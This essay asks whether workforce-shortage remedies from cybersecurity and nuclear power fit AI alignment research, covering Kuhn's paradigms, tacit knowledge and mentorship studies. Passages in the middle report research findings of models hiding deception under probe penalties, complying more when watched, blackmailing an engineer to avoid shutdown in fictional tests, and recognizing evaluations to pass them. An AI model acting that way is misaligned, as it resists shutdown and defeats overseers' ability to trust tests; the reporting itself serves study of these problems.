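# Where workforce shortages in cybersecurity and nuclear power mislead as precedents for AI alignment research

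## What the comparison claims and how to test it

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave safely and pursue the goals their developers intend. In much of this work, a researcher gives a trained model some new kind of training, then checks whether it still behaves well in situations that the training did not cover. Other researchers try to work out from a network's internal computations why it gave the answer it did, and a few do mathematics about systems that nobody has built yet. The field is small, and its researchers work in AI companies, universities, nonprofits and some government institutes. They are rarely given a problem with a known method for solving it, and choosing the problem is a large part of their job.

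People who fund, run or write about AI alignment research often say the field has too few researchers. Some of them look for guidance to cybersecurity and nuclear power, where employers have long worried about staff shortages and have created courses, certificates and licenses in response. Whether those industries are a good guide depends first on what their workers do day to day.

### Two operational jobs

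An operational role is a job whose tasks and standard of performance are set before anyone is hired. Reactor operator is about as pure an example as exists. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists twenty tasks for the job, beginning with adjusting the controls that set the reactor's power "following standard procedures".

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses these operators, and its *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for its inspectors, describes a typical shift. The shift starts with a handover and a briefing on the state of the plant. One licensed operator then watches the control panels and makes routine adjustments, while a colleague runs tests and handles anything distracting. When an unexpected alarm sounds, the operator silences it, reports it to the supervisor (who repeats the message back), takes any immediate action,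 checks that no other alarm has come in at the same time, and acknowledges it. The operator then turns to the written procedure for that alarm, which gives its trigger point, possible causes and required response, and works through the response even if the alarm has already cleared. Any deliberate change to the nuclear reaction needs the supervisor's approval and a check by another licensed operator.

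The training follows the same logic. After the Three Mile Island accident, plants adopted programs that break the job into tasks, derive learning objectives from them, and test trainees on each objective. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, about 5,200 people worked as nuclear reactor operators in the United States in 2025. They must pass the NRC's licensing exam, then further exams every year to keep the license.

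Even reactor operators can't rely on written procedures for everything. When a reactor shuts down suddenly, alarms can arrive faster than anyone can answer them one by one, so the crew suspends the formal response and decides which alarms matter. The twenty tasks O*NET lists also include diagnosing abnormalities and revising procedures.

Security analysts are far more numerous, and their work is less strictly defined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* puts US employment at 192,900 in 2025, spread across computer services, finance, consulting and other industries. Many of them work in a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's networks for break-ins. Surveys divide the center's staff into tiers. In the fullest recent one, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), tier 1 sorts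 incoming alerts, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders that no alert has caught.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the best description of a tier 1 shift. For this 14-month study, two doctoral students took jobs as analysts in a university's security operations center. For a typical alert, the analyst looks up an outside address in threat databases, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, traces that machine to a device, and traces the device to a person. Each lookup happens in a different system, so analysts spend much of the shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting. Deciding whether the alert is a real intrusion takes a small fraction of the time.

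That decision still draws on knowledge that isn't in any manual. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts combined formal procedures with local knowledge of the organization's systems, users and recurring false alarms, and that they reached the same conclusion in different ways. Past alerts are also of limited help. *SherAgent* (2026), which presents a system for automating investigations, analyzes 596 alerts from working centers and reports that more than half were of a type that had not occurred there before. A single severe alert took a human analyst 10 to 20 minutes. The job is therefore operational in outline (a queue, a verdict on each item, a written record), but much of it depends on the analyst's judgment.

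### What counts as a shortage

Economists have no agreed definition of a labor shortage. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) gives a workable one: a sustained state in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions, in a given place and at a given time. The shortage is Q<sub>D</sub> − Q<sub>S</sub>, the quantity of labor demanded minus the quantity supplied at the current wage. If employers would hire 1,000 analysts at $100,000 a year but only 800 people would take the job at that salary, the shortage is 200. At $120,000, more people would take the job and employers would hire fewer analysts, so the shortage would shrink or disappear.

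Shortages in this sense are hard to identify in practice, because a healthy labor market always has some vacancies and no sharp line separates a tight market from one with a shortage. Barnow and colleagues therefore looked at what employers did. They checked whether employers advertised more widely, paid bonuses, lowered their minimum requirements, trained people themselves or raised pay. They studied four occupations reputed to have shortages, including pharmacists and physical therapists, and found no current shortage in any of them. They did the research during a severe recession, which may partly explain the result. Still, it is a reason not to treat an industry's complaints of a shortage as a measurement of one.

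A workforce gap, by contrast, is the number of people said to be needed minus the number employed, without reference to wages. *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap*, by the US nonprofit Business Executives for National Security (BENS), cites private estimates of up to 522,000 unfilled cybersecurity roles in the United States and North America. That is more than two and a half times the number of information security analysts employed in the United States. "Cybersecurity roles" include many other jobs, so the categories don't match, but the size of the figure suggests how much depends on who decides what is "needed".

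A "shortage" can mean three different things. Too few people may be willing to do the job, which employers can address with better pay or wider recruitment. Plenty of people may apply but be unable to do the work, in which case training is the obvious answer. Or capable people may be available, but nobody has the money to hire them.

The cybersecurity shortage looks less and less like a simple lack of people. *Cracking Cyber's Talent Gap Challenge* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, describes employers who say they cannot find talent and candidates who say they cannot find jobs, and blames how organizations define roles and develop staff. SANS surveyed nearly 3,400 cybersecurity and personnel managers in 2025 and reported that organizations now put skills ahead of headcount. SANS sells security training and certificates, so it has an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with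 Lee's account. If both are right, a campaign to attract more beginners would lead to more rejected applications.

The lack of funded posts is the easiest to overlook, because it can exist while every vacancy is full. Barnow and colleagues call it a "social demand shortage", a term from the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron for when the market provides fewer workers than society would like. They apply the term to regulated occupations with low pay, but it also fits alignment well. If alignment research benefits the public, the companies and donors who pay for it may fund fewer posts than the public would want, without any employer noticing a problem. Training more researchers would not fix that, because more people would be competing for the same jobs.

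### The comparison and the argument against it

The comparison usually holds that when a field reports a workforce gap, educators and certifying bodies expand, so alignment should respond to its own gap in the same way. In cybersecurity, the World Economic Forum (2025) responds to a reported skills gap with a framework for attracting, educating, recruiting and retaining people. The Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, describes AI safety in the same terms: a gap between "needed and available researchers", a pipeline that grows more slowly than demand, and insufficient training pathways as a bottleneck. Its numbers deserve no weight, but it is a useful example of how easily the language of one field can be applied to the other.

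This reasoning has a weakness even before it is applied to alignment. Cybersecurity reported a workforce gap and expanded its training, but that does not show that the training closed the gap. Anyone who cites the industry as a precedent also needs to show what the training achieved.

The case against the comparison goes further, and it can be stated in three premises.

1. The remedies that operational fields use against shortages rely on defined competencies, many employers and stable tasks.
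2. Alignment research lacks all three.
3. Alignment research also needs research judgment (the ability to choose promising questions, scope them and tell whether a result matters), and those remedies do not produce it.

Conclusion: the remedies mislead when people take them as precedents for alignment research.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Defined competencies are central to operator training, but a reactor operator's license is valid at only one plant, and an operator who moves must earn a new one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Licensing therefore works in nuclear power without a large market of employers who all accept the same license. Having many employers may matter for a portable certificate, like those security analysts earn, but not for a license tied to one plant. "Stable tasks" also needs qualifying, because many security alerts have no precedent and only the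 routine for handling them stays stable.

Premise 2 makes three claims, each a matter of degree, and critics could grant one and dispute the others. Some would say that parts of alignment research have settled enough to have competencies worth listing. Their dispute is about whether the field is still "preparadigmatic", meaning it lacks shared concepts, methods and examples of solved problems. Premise 3 depends on what counts as an operational remedy. A classroom course followed by an exam probably does not teach anyone to choose a good research question, but a long apprenticeship under an experienced colleague might. Nuclear plants use a similar approach, in which operators typically start unlicensed and learn on the job before they sit the exam.

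Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to research, not to AI safety jobs with fixed duties. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a remedy which relies on some feature is no guide where that feature is missing. Philosophers who study analogy have worked on this assumption.

### A test for borrowed lessons

In an argument from analogy, one case (the source) resembles another (the target) in certain known respects, so a further feature of the source plausibly holds for the target too. Here the source is cybersecurity or nuclear power, the target is alignment research, and the further feature is that expanding training and certification relieves a shortage.

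Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys attempts to separate good arguments by analogy from bad ones. It uses three terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the list of accepted similarities, such as the fact that all these fields deal with dangerous failures of complex technology. The negative analogy is the list of accepted differences, such as the fact that a US reactor operator needs a federal license and an alignment researcher does not. The neutral analogy is whatever holds in the source (cybersecurity or nuclear power) but may or may not hold in the target (alignment research). Whether an exam could pick out good alignment researchers is, at the outset, part of the neutral analogy.

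Counting the entries and going with the longer list does not work, as one of Bartha's examples shows. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which has prompted the suggestion that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold works against life, so this extra similarity weakens the argument, and the ancient planet was probably the better home for life.

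In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse saw that an analogy depends on how the features within each case are related. She set an analogy out as a table with one column for each case, where relations across the table are similarities and relations down a column connect one feature of a case to another, as cause to effect. For a good argument she required, among other things, that the relations down the source column be causal, and that no essential property or causal relation of the source be known to fail in the target. Bartha thinks this is on the right track but too strict. Mathematicians argue well by analogy without any causal relations, and which properties are "essential" depends on what one is trying to infer.

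His own account keeps the core of Hesse's idea in two conditions. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected, in the source, to the feature one hopes to carry over. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. A difference is critical if it removes something the connection depended on.

For workforce policy, this reduces to the transfer test, under which a lesson carries over only if the feature that produced it is also present in the new case. Applying the test means stating what the remedy achieved in the operational field, identifying the feature that made it work there, and looking for that feature in alignment research. The test is a little stricter than Bartha's second condition, which can be met even when the feature's presence is unknown. Bartha is asking when an idea is worth taking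 seriously, so "could hold" is enough, but somebody about to spend several years' budget on a training program should want stronger evidence. If nobody knows whether the feature is present, the sensible response is a small trial.

Likewise, failing the test only removes the support that the precedent gave the remedy. The remedy might still work in alignment for another reason, but its advocates would have to supply that reason.

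Certifying more people puts more competent workers into jobs only if the certificate predicts performance. Otherwise, certificate holders are no better than anyone else, and employers learn nothing from the certificate. There is good reason to expect nuclear power training and tests to predict performance to some degree, because they are based on an analysis of operators' tasks. The law also allows only licensed operators to run a reactor, so each new license enlarges the pool of people a plant may put at the controls, even if the exam predicts performance poorly. In cybersecurity, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that many employers prefer certified candidates, but this preference does not show whether certified analysts do the job better.

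Alignment research has no licensing law, so a certificate would be valuable only if it predicted how well people do the work. Its designers would need to know which tasks to test and what good performance on them looks like. If they don't, the campaign fails the transfer test. It could also do harm. Barnow and colleagues point out that stiffer entry requirements, such as the doctorate pharmacists now need, raise the cost of qualifying and can make a tight labor market tighter.

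## What "preparadigmatic" means and whether alignment fits

A certificate for alignment researchers would need an agreed standard of good work, and people in the field often say that none exists yet. They call the field "preparadigmatic", a term they take from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. His book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes how a science moves from rival schools to shared methods. Kuhn thought this took more than general scientific ability, because someone who knows how to be scientific but knows nothing about electricity could legitimately reach any of several incompatible conclusions about it. If alignment is in that state, hiring talented physicists won't by itself make its researchers agree.

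### Kuhn's account

Kuhn's most detailed example is research on electricity in the early eighteenth century. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the book's second chapter, he counts almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group thought attraction and the generation of charge by rubbing were the basic phenomena, and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another group regarded attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Both had trouble explaining conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, but struggled to explain attraction and repulsion. These people did real experiments and mostly read each other's work, but they had no common list of facts that any theory had to explain, so each school could concentrate on the evidence that suited it.

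Some of the fluid theorists tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin explained how the jar worked. His success won over most other electricians, even though his theory could not explain why negatively charged bodies repel each other. After that, researchers spent less time arguing about fundamentals. They chose particular phenomena and built special equipment to study them in far more detail.

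Kuhn called an achievement like Franklin's a paradigm. He also used the word for the whole package of theories, instruments and values that a scientific community shares, and critics complained that he used it too loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* calls the narrower kind of paradigm an exemplar, meaning a solved problem that researchers treat as a model. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and gives researchers a standard for judging the solutions.

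Students also learn from exemplars. According to Kuhn, scientists who trained on the same ones rarely disagree about fundamentals later. Before a field has exemplars, a teacher can only pass on the approach of one school, and the school may not last. Jean-Antoine Nollet, who opposed Franklin's theory, was the most influential electrical researcher in continental Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Franklin reported that Nollet lived to see his school reduced to himself and one pupil.

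A guide from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kuhn was describing the natural sciences and did not expect the same pattern in the social sciences or humanities. Kuhn also treated medicine, technology and law as exceptions. In the natural sciences, specialist journals and societies usually appeared around the time of a field's first paradigm, but medicine, technology and law exist to meet a social need and did not need a paradigm to become organized. Alignment research also exists to meet a social need, so its workshops and fellowships are poor evidence that it has a paradigm.

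### Young, difficult and fast-moving fields

A field can be young without being preparadigmatic. Kuhn's example is biochemistry, which grew out of specialties that had already matured and so never went through a period of competing schools. Optics, by contrast, was still preparadigmatic after some two thousand years, because students of light had no generally accepted view of what it was from antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century.

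A field can also face very hard problems without being preparadigmatic. Complexity theorists have failed for more than fifty years to settle whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), but they agree on what would count as a proof.

Work on making AI models more capable is a clear example of a fast-moving field with settled methods. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, covers a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials. There, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI contrasted capabilities, which improve predictably with more computing power and data, with reliability, for which researchers have many partial approaches and no recipe. Reliability lacks a standard way to make progress even though both areas are moving at the pace of the same technology.

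Disagreement among alignment researchers would be better evidence that the field lacks a paradigm than the fact that it is young, difficult and fast-moving.

### Measuring agreement

Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon tried to measure this in *The Structure of Scientific Fields and the Functioning of University Graduate Departments* (1972). They surveyed the faculty of 80 university departments in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science, and asked them to rank seven fields by their consensus on theory and method. Physics and chemistry ranked highest, and sociology and political science lowest. Physicists and chemists also reported more agreement with their colleagues about what to teach and what to require for a degree. Lodahl and Gordon concluded that consensus made both teaching and research easier.

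The ranking partly measures reputation, since people were judging fields other than their own. Physics and sociology departments differed in other ways, such as funding, that might explain some of the results. But the finding on courses is closely relevant to training alignment researchers. If professors in a low-consensus field can't agree on a curriculum for their own students, a certifying body would have trouble writing one for everybody. A similar survey of alignment researchers would be cheap. Each researcher could name the five best results of the past two years, and whoever ran the survey could count how often the answers overlap.

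The sociologist Richard Whitley drew a finer distinction in *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984). He asked how much "task uncertainty" researchers face, and split it into two kinds. Technical uncertainty is about whether a technique works reliably and whether people can agree on what its results mean. Strategic uncertainty is about which problems matter and which ways of attacking them deserve the effort.

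A tier 1 security analyst who meets an unfamiliar alert faces some technical uncertainty but almost no strategic uncertainty, because the queue determines what they look at next. An alignment researcher may face a lot of both. Training can reduce technical uncertainty if somebody has a reliable technique to teach, but it's harder to see how a course would reduce strategic uncertainty.

### Shimi and Kwa on alignment

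Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment research produces knowledge, sees a sign that the field has no paradigm in how readers place new research. They usually look at who wrote it, because the schools of thought belong to particular researchers or labs. In complexity theory, the author's name hardly matters because a paper usually proves one of a few kinds of result, such as a lower bound, and anyone with basic training can interpret it.

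Shimi would prefer alignment researchers to state which kind of AI they are assuming and what they mean by "well-behaved", and to let several answers coexist, rather than hurry to adopt a single paradigm. They could build the field around an underlying concept, such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make alignment easy, but historically that sort of progress has taken decades or centuries. If they instead fixed a definition of the problem now, they might make steady progress on the wrong problem.

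Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people who call alignment preparadigmatic often misread Kuhn. Some of them infer that they should put a lot of effort into explaining their own concepts to one another. In Kwa's reading, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that rival schools also consider important, so researchers should find out what those problems are and solve some of them. The history of electricity supports this reading, because Franklin won people over by explaining the Leyden jar.

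Kwa also thinks alignment researchers have made too much of Kuhn. Physicists without a shared framework can disagree about what it means to explain something. Alignment researchers are trying to build a particular thing, an advanced AI that is good for humanity, so Kwa thinks they largely agree about ends and are confused about means. On this view, they could learn more from big engineering projects like the Apollo program. Shimi partly agrees, and describes alignment as the search for a solution to a specific problem. Kwa adds that Kuhn's theory has little clear support beyond the case studies in his book, and would like to see a study that defines terms such as "paradigm" and tests them on data. Lodahl and Gordon's survey partly does this, but it measured consensus at only one moment, so it could not test whether fields acquire consensus in the way Kuhn describes.

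One problem with the Apollo comparison is that everyone could tell whether the astronauts had come back. Gleave argued in Seoul that researchers don't know how to build reliably safe AI systems and wouldn't recognize one if they built it. If he is right, agreeing on goals helps them much less than it helped Apollo's engineers. The goals are also vaguer than Kwa suggests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that subfields share the term "alignment" but differ in motivation and scope.

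Shimi seems right that the field lacked shared standards for judging results, at least when he was writing. Kwa's advice about what to do next could still be correct. Research from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether Shimi's description is out of date.

### Weak measurements and a possible exemplar

Several of the Seoul talks were about instruments that don't measure what researchers had thought. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, often assume that a model represents each concept as a single direction in the space of its internal activity. Atticus Geiger of the AI company Goodfire argued that models instead represent concepts as curved, multidimensional shapes. Labeling a direction "deception" does not show that it plays any part in deceiving people. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI had tried using probes (detectors that read the model's internal activity) to penalize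 deception during training. Heavier penalties mostly taught models to hide what they were doing, but at some settings the probe led models to do honest work where they would otherwise have cheated.

Evaluations of outward behavior have similar faults. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan found that models comply with developers' instructions more often when they believe someone is monitoring them. This effect grows as the stated chance of monitoring rises. Noam Brown of OpenAI described a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%. The small difference hid a large improvement, because the older model thought for longer before answering.

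In Whitley's terms, this is high technical uncertainty. It doesn't prove that the field has no paradigm, since people need some shared idea of a good measurement before they can agree that the existing ones are bad. Cundy and Wang studied different things with different methods but reached compatible conclusions about when a measurement fails. FAR.AI chose the speakers and does its own research on reliability, so the theme's prominence partly reflects the organizers' interests.

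*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), may be the best candidate for an exemplar in recent alignment research. It addresses a problem that people outside the company also recognized. Models from several developers had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The team first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

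The team then tried less direct training data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well on the original test as about 85 million tokens of the closely matching dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misbehavior rose to 19%.

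This work does some of what Kuhn expected of an exemplar. It raises a new puzzle (why should giving advice teach a model more than examples of good conduct do?) and shows how to attack it, by changing one ingredient of the training data at a time. It also applies a standard that other teams could adopt, that a training method should improve behavior in situations that don't resemble the training. But Kutasov and colleagues repeatedly call their results surprising, which suggests they had no theory that predicted them. They also worked only on Anthropic's models. Franklin's explanation became a paradigm when members of rival schools accepted it, and seven months is too short to tell whether that will happen here.

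Jack Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, has since given a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training failed to carry over to other tests. Both suggest that researchers have not settled how to do alignment training.

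Lindsey mainly described a change of plan at Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components that people can interpret. Over the past year it has moved toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. Lindsey's reasons are mostly that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and that recent incidents need investigation. In Kuhn's history, a school usually declines because a rival has solved something impressive, but Anthropic's team changed course largely because the models had changed. This looks more like Whitley's strategic uncertainty. Someone who had spent two years training for the old plan would find that the priorities had changed.

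### Whether interpretability has a paradigm

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, and its reasons had more to do with results. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains what went wrong with sparse autoencoders, which the team worked on for much of 2024. These tools re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope to name. The team scored the tools by how closely the features reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew whether a better score meant a more useful tool. Tests on practical tasks were more informative, and some results were disappointing. For example, the team had predicted that detectors built from these features would hold up better in unfamiliar situations, but this was mostly false.

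The team now wants researchers to judge their work by "proxy tasks", which are concrete tests that stand in for a larger goal. In one, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. If most of the field adopted tests like this, it would have a shared standard for judging solutions.

That hasn't happened yet. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the proposal, objects that a project can aim either to understand a model or to change its behavior, and that judging work by the second aim crowds out the first. People who accept this objection may consider a result a failure when the DeepMind team considers it progress. Kuhn described this sort of disagreement among rival schools.

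The sizes of the two camps suggest neither had won in 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers did pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated 100 to 200 for the more ambitious approach. The border between them is blurry, and at least one researcher, Lee Sharkey, is on both lists.

Papers about the state of interpretability also suggest that its foundations are unsettled. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a definition of the field that requires its explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other things. They argue that the field can succeed only if a conjecture about explanations is true. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want philosophers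 to help clarify the field's concepts and refine its methods. These papers aren't conclusive, since physicists sometimes debate the foundations of physics too, but physicists rarely have to define their field before starting work.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, sorts interpretability into three "paradigms", including the study of models after training and the design of models that are easier to understand from the start. It calls them complementary, and each can help the others. Kuhn's early schools competed to explain the same phenomena, so the review's paradigms are closer to specialties.

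Some divisions in the field are not about fundamentals. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the "mechanistic" researchers published much of their early work on blogs and forums, while a separate community studied language models in academic venues. Members of the academic community accused the mechanistic researchers of rediscovering methods it already had. If so, the two communities shared some methods, and better communication might bring them together, but the dispute over what counts as progress will be harder to resolve.

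### Agents and evaluations

The label "preparadigmatic" fits some parts of alignment research much better than others, and it fits theoretical work on agents best. Theorists study, often with mathematics, how systems that pursue goals would reason and behave, and for a long time they had no capable artificial agents to test their answers on. Basic assumptions are still unsettled. For example, in Seoul, Iulian Serban of the nonprofit LawZero presented a design for an AI that reasons about the world without wanting anything. The design assumes that intelligence and agency are separable, which Serban acknowledged is unproven. A theorist who thinks that any sufficiently capable system will develop goals would reject the project from the start. Kuhn described the same situation in optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

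Model evaluation is more settled. Around the start of 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced Bloom, an open-source tool for automated behavior tests, and a new version of Petri, an automated auditing tool, with 70 more scenarios. Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute told the Seoul workshop that countries are converging on the same basic toolkit: red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), capability tests and incident reports. The Korean institute and partners in Singapore spent six months studying whether AI agents leak sensitive data, using twelve scenarios and two independent testing systems. Both sides found that an agent can complete its task perfectly and still leak the data. A comparable replication would be hard to find in the theory of agents.

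But evaluators agree more on procedures than on what the scores mean. When Anthropic ran its standard alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior was unexpectedly 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

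FAR.AI's earlier report, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes a field that is maturing from exploratory research toward concrete, tractable problems. That description fits evaluation but is optimistic for agent theory. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes setting standards for the whole field through enforceable written rules, such as requiring researchers to register their predictions in advance. It builds on essays by Nora Ammann about what counts as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress. Such rules might well prevent some bad research, but on Kuhn's account they cannot replace an exemplar, because the electricians got their common standards from a result that impressed them.

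For training, the differences between these areas matter more than whether the field as a whole is preparadigmatic. An instructor could write down how to run a shared evaluation tool and test whether a newcomer can do it, although it would be much harder to test whether the newcomer can judge when to believe the score. In agent theory, a newcomer still has to learn the subject from one school and takes the same risk as Nollet's pupil.

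## Research judgment and how it is learned

Knowing when to believe a test score is one part of research judgment, which many alignment researchers call "research taste". To see the other parts, suppose a researcher wonders whether AI models behave worse when they think nobody is watching. She first has to decide whether to spend several months on this question instead of others. Then she has to narrow it enough to finish, perhaps to two models and one kind of misbehavior. If the first experiments show nothing, she has to decide whether to stop or look for a fault in her setup. And if misbehavior falls to zero, she has to work out whether the models are behaving well or have noticed that they are being tested.

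Reactor operators need judgment too, especially in an emergency, but they can practice on a control-room simulator. The instructor chooses the fault, such as a leaking pipe, and so knows what the crew should conclude and which procedure it should follow. A crew that misreads the fault learns of its mistake the same day and can repeat the exercise.

Alignment researchers can imitate simulator training for some parts of their job. The hidden-goal tests in interpretability have a right answer, and a newcomer who tried twenty of them would probably get better at reading ambiguous evidence. It's much harder to build a simulator for choosing research questions. An instructor grading a newcomer's choice would have to know which lines of research will prove useful, and the field disagrees about that.

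### Learning to build a laser

Much of research judgment seems to be tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge spreads by following physicists who were trying to copy the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. Builders had to pass an even electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure, where current tends to jump across in an arc. Someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days.

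In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had got one working that way. Those who succeeded did so after visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had one, and four of the twelve transfers he traced involved somebody moving between laboratories for a longer stay. Every laboratory that taught others had built the laser itself. Collins twice heard of people who had failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

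In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins later gave an example of what the written sources left out. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold a big capacitor close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show that the length of the connecting lead mattered, so people who had only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. Their laser did not work because the lead was too long, which made its inductance too high.

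Sometimes the teachers did not know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found this impossible. A third filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a fourth used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Some of the difficulty came from secrecy. The British universities were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. Collins also thought the early articles were written mainly to claim priority. He conceded that a new, experimental field suited his argument unusually well.

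Collins showed that people pass on technical skill through personal contact, but not that they learn to choose good research questions that way. The physicists he studied already knew what they wanted to build, and they could tell whether their laser worked. Choosing questions might depend even more on contact, since it is harder to write down, but that needs separate evidence.

### Supervisors and their students

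If students pick up judgment from their supervisors, the students of better researchers should have better careers. They do, but talented students also seek out the best departments, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that judgment is taught. *Quality Matters* (2010), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, gets around this problem by studying the dismissal of professors in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, 41 of the 224 mathematics professors at German universities had lost their posts. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

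Waldinger studied 690 students who received mathematics doctorates between 1923 and 1938. To measure the quality of a department, he gave each professor a score based on articles in leading journals from 1925 to 1932. A professor with two such articles, which other researchers later cited 10 and 6 times, scored (10 + 6) / 8 years = 2. The department's quality was the average score of the professors still there. Leaving out some controls, his model was:

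student's outcome = a + b × (faculty quality) + c × (students per professor) + department effect + year effect + error

The department effect removes lasting differences between, say, Göttingen and Rostock, and the year effect removes whatever happened to all students at once. Waldinger estimated b, the number of interest, from the changes in quality that the dismissals caused, because students had not chosen those changes.

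He found that an increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%. These effects were large and lasted for whole careers.

Students may have suffered from the upheaval rather than from the loss of good teachers. Waldinger's data help separate the two explanations, because some departments lost professors whose scores were below the department's average. It is harder to separate the effect of good teaching from that of the contacts good professors give their students. *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study of the same dismissals, reports that the quality of local colleagues mattered a great deal for doctoral students but did not affect professors' own productivity. It attributes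 the difference to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university. If so, part of what the students lost may have been contacts.

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) came closer to isolating the supervisor's own skill. The study used records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. It matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors whose records up to that point were similar on 11 measures, including citations, publications and number of students. It counted only those of the future winners' students who graduated before the prize, so the prize could not have attracted them.

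In the raw data, the future winners' protégés were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After the researchers controlled for other predictors of success, the figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The controls included the protégés' own citations, which good mentoring might have raised, so the lower figures may understate the effect.

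Ma and colleagues suggest that future prizewinners pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems and frame questions, but they did not measure this. The prizewinners might simply have been better at spotting talented students. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* reports that prizes also tend to stay within narrow networks of people who trained one another, so connections might explain some of the gap. The raw citation advantage was only 1.8 times, much smaller than the prize advantage, as one would expect if connections helped people win prizes.

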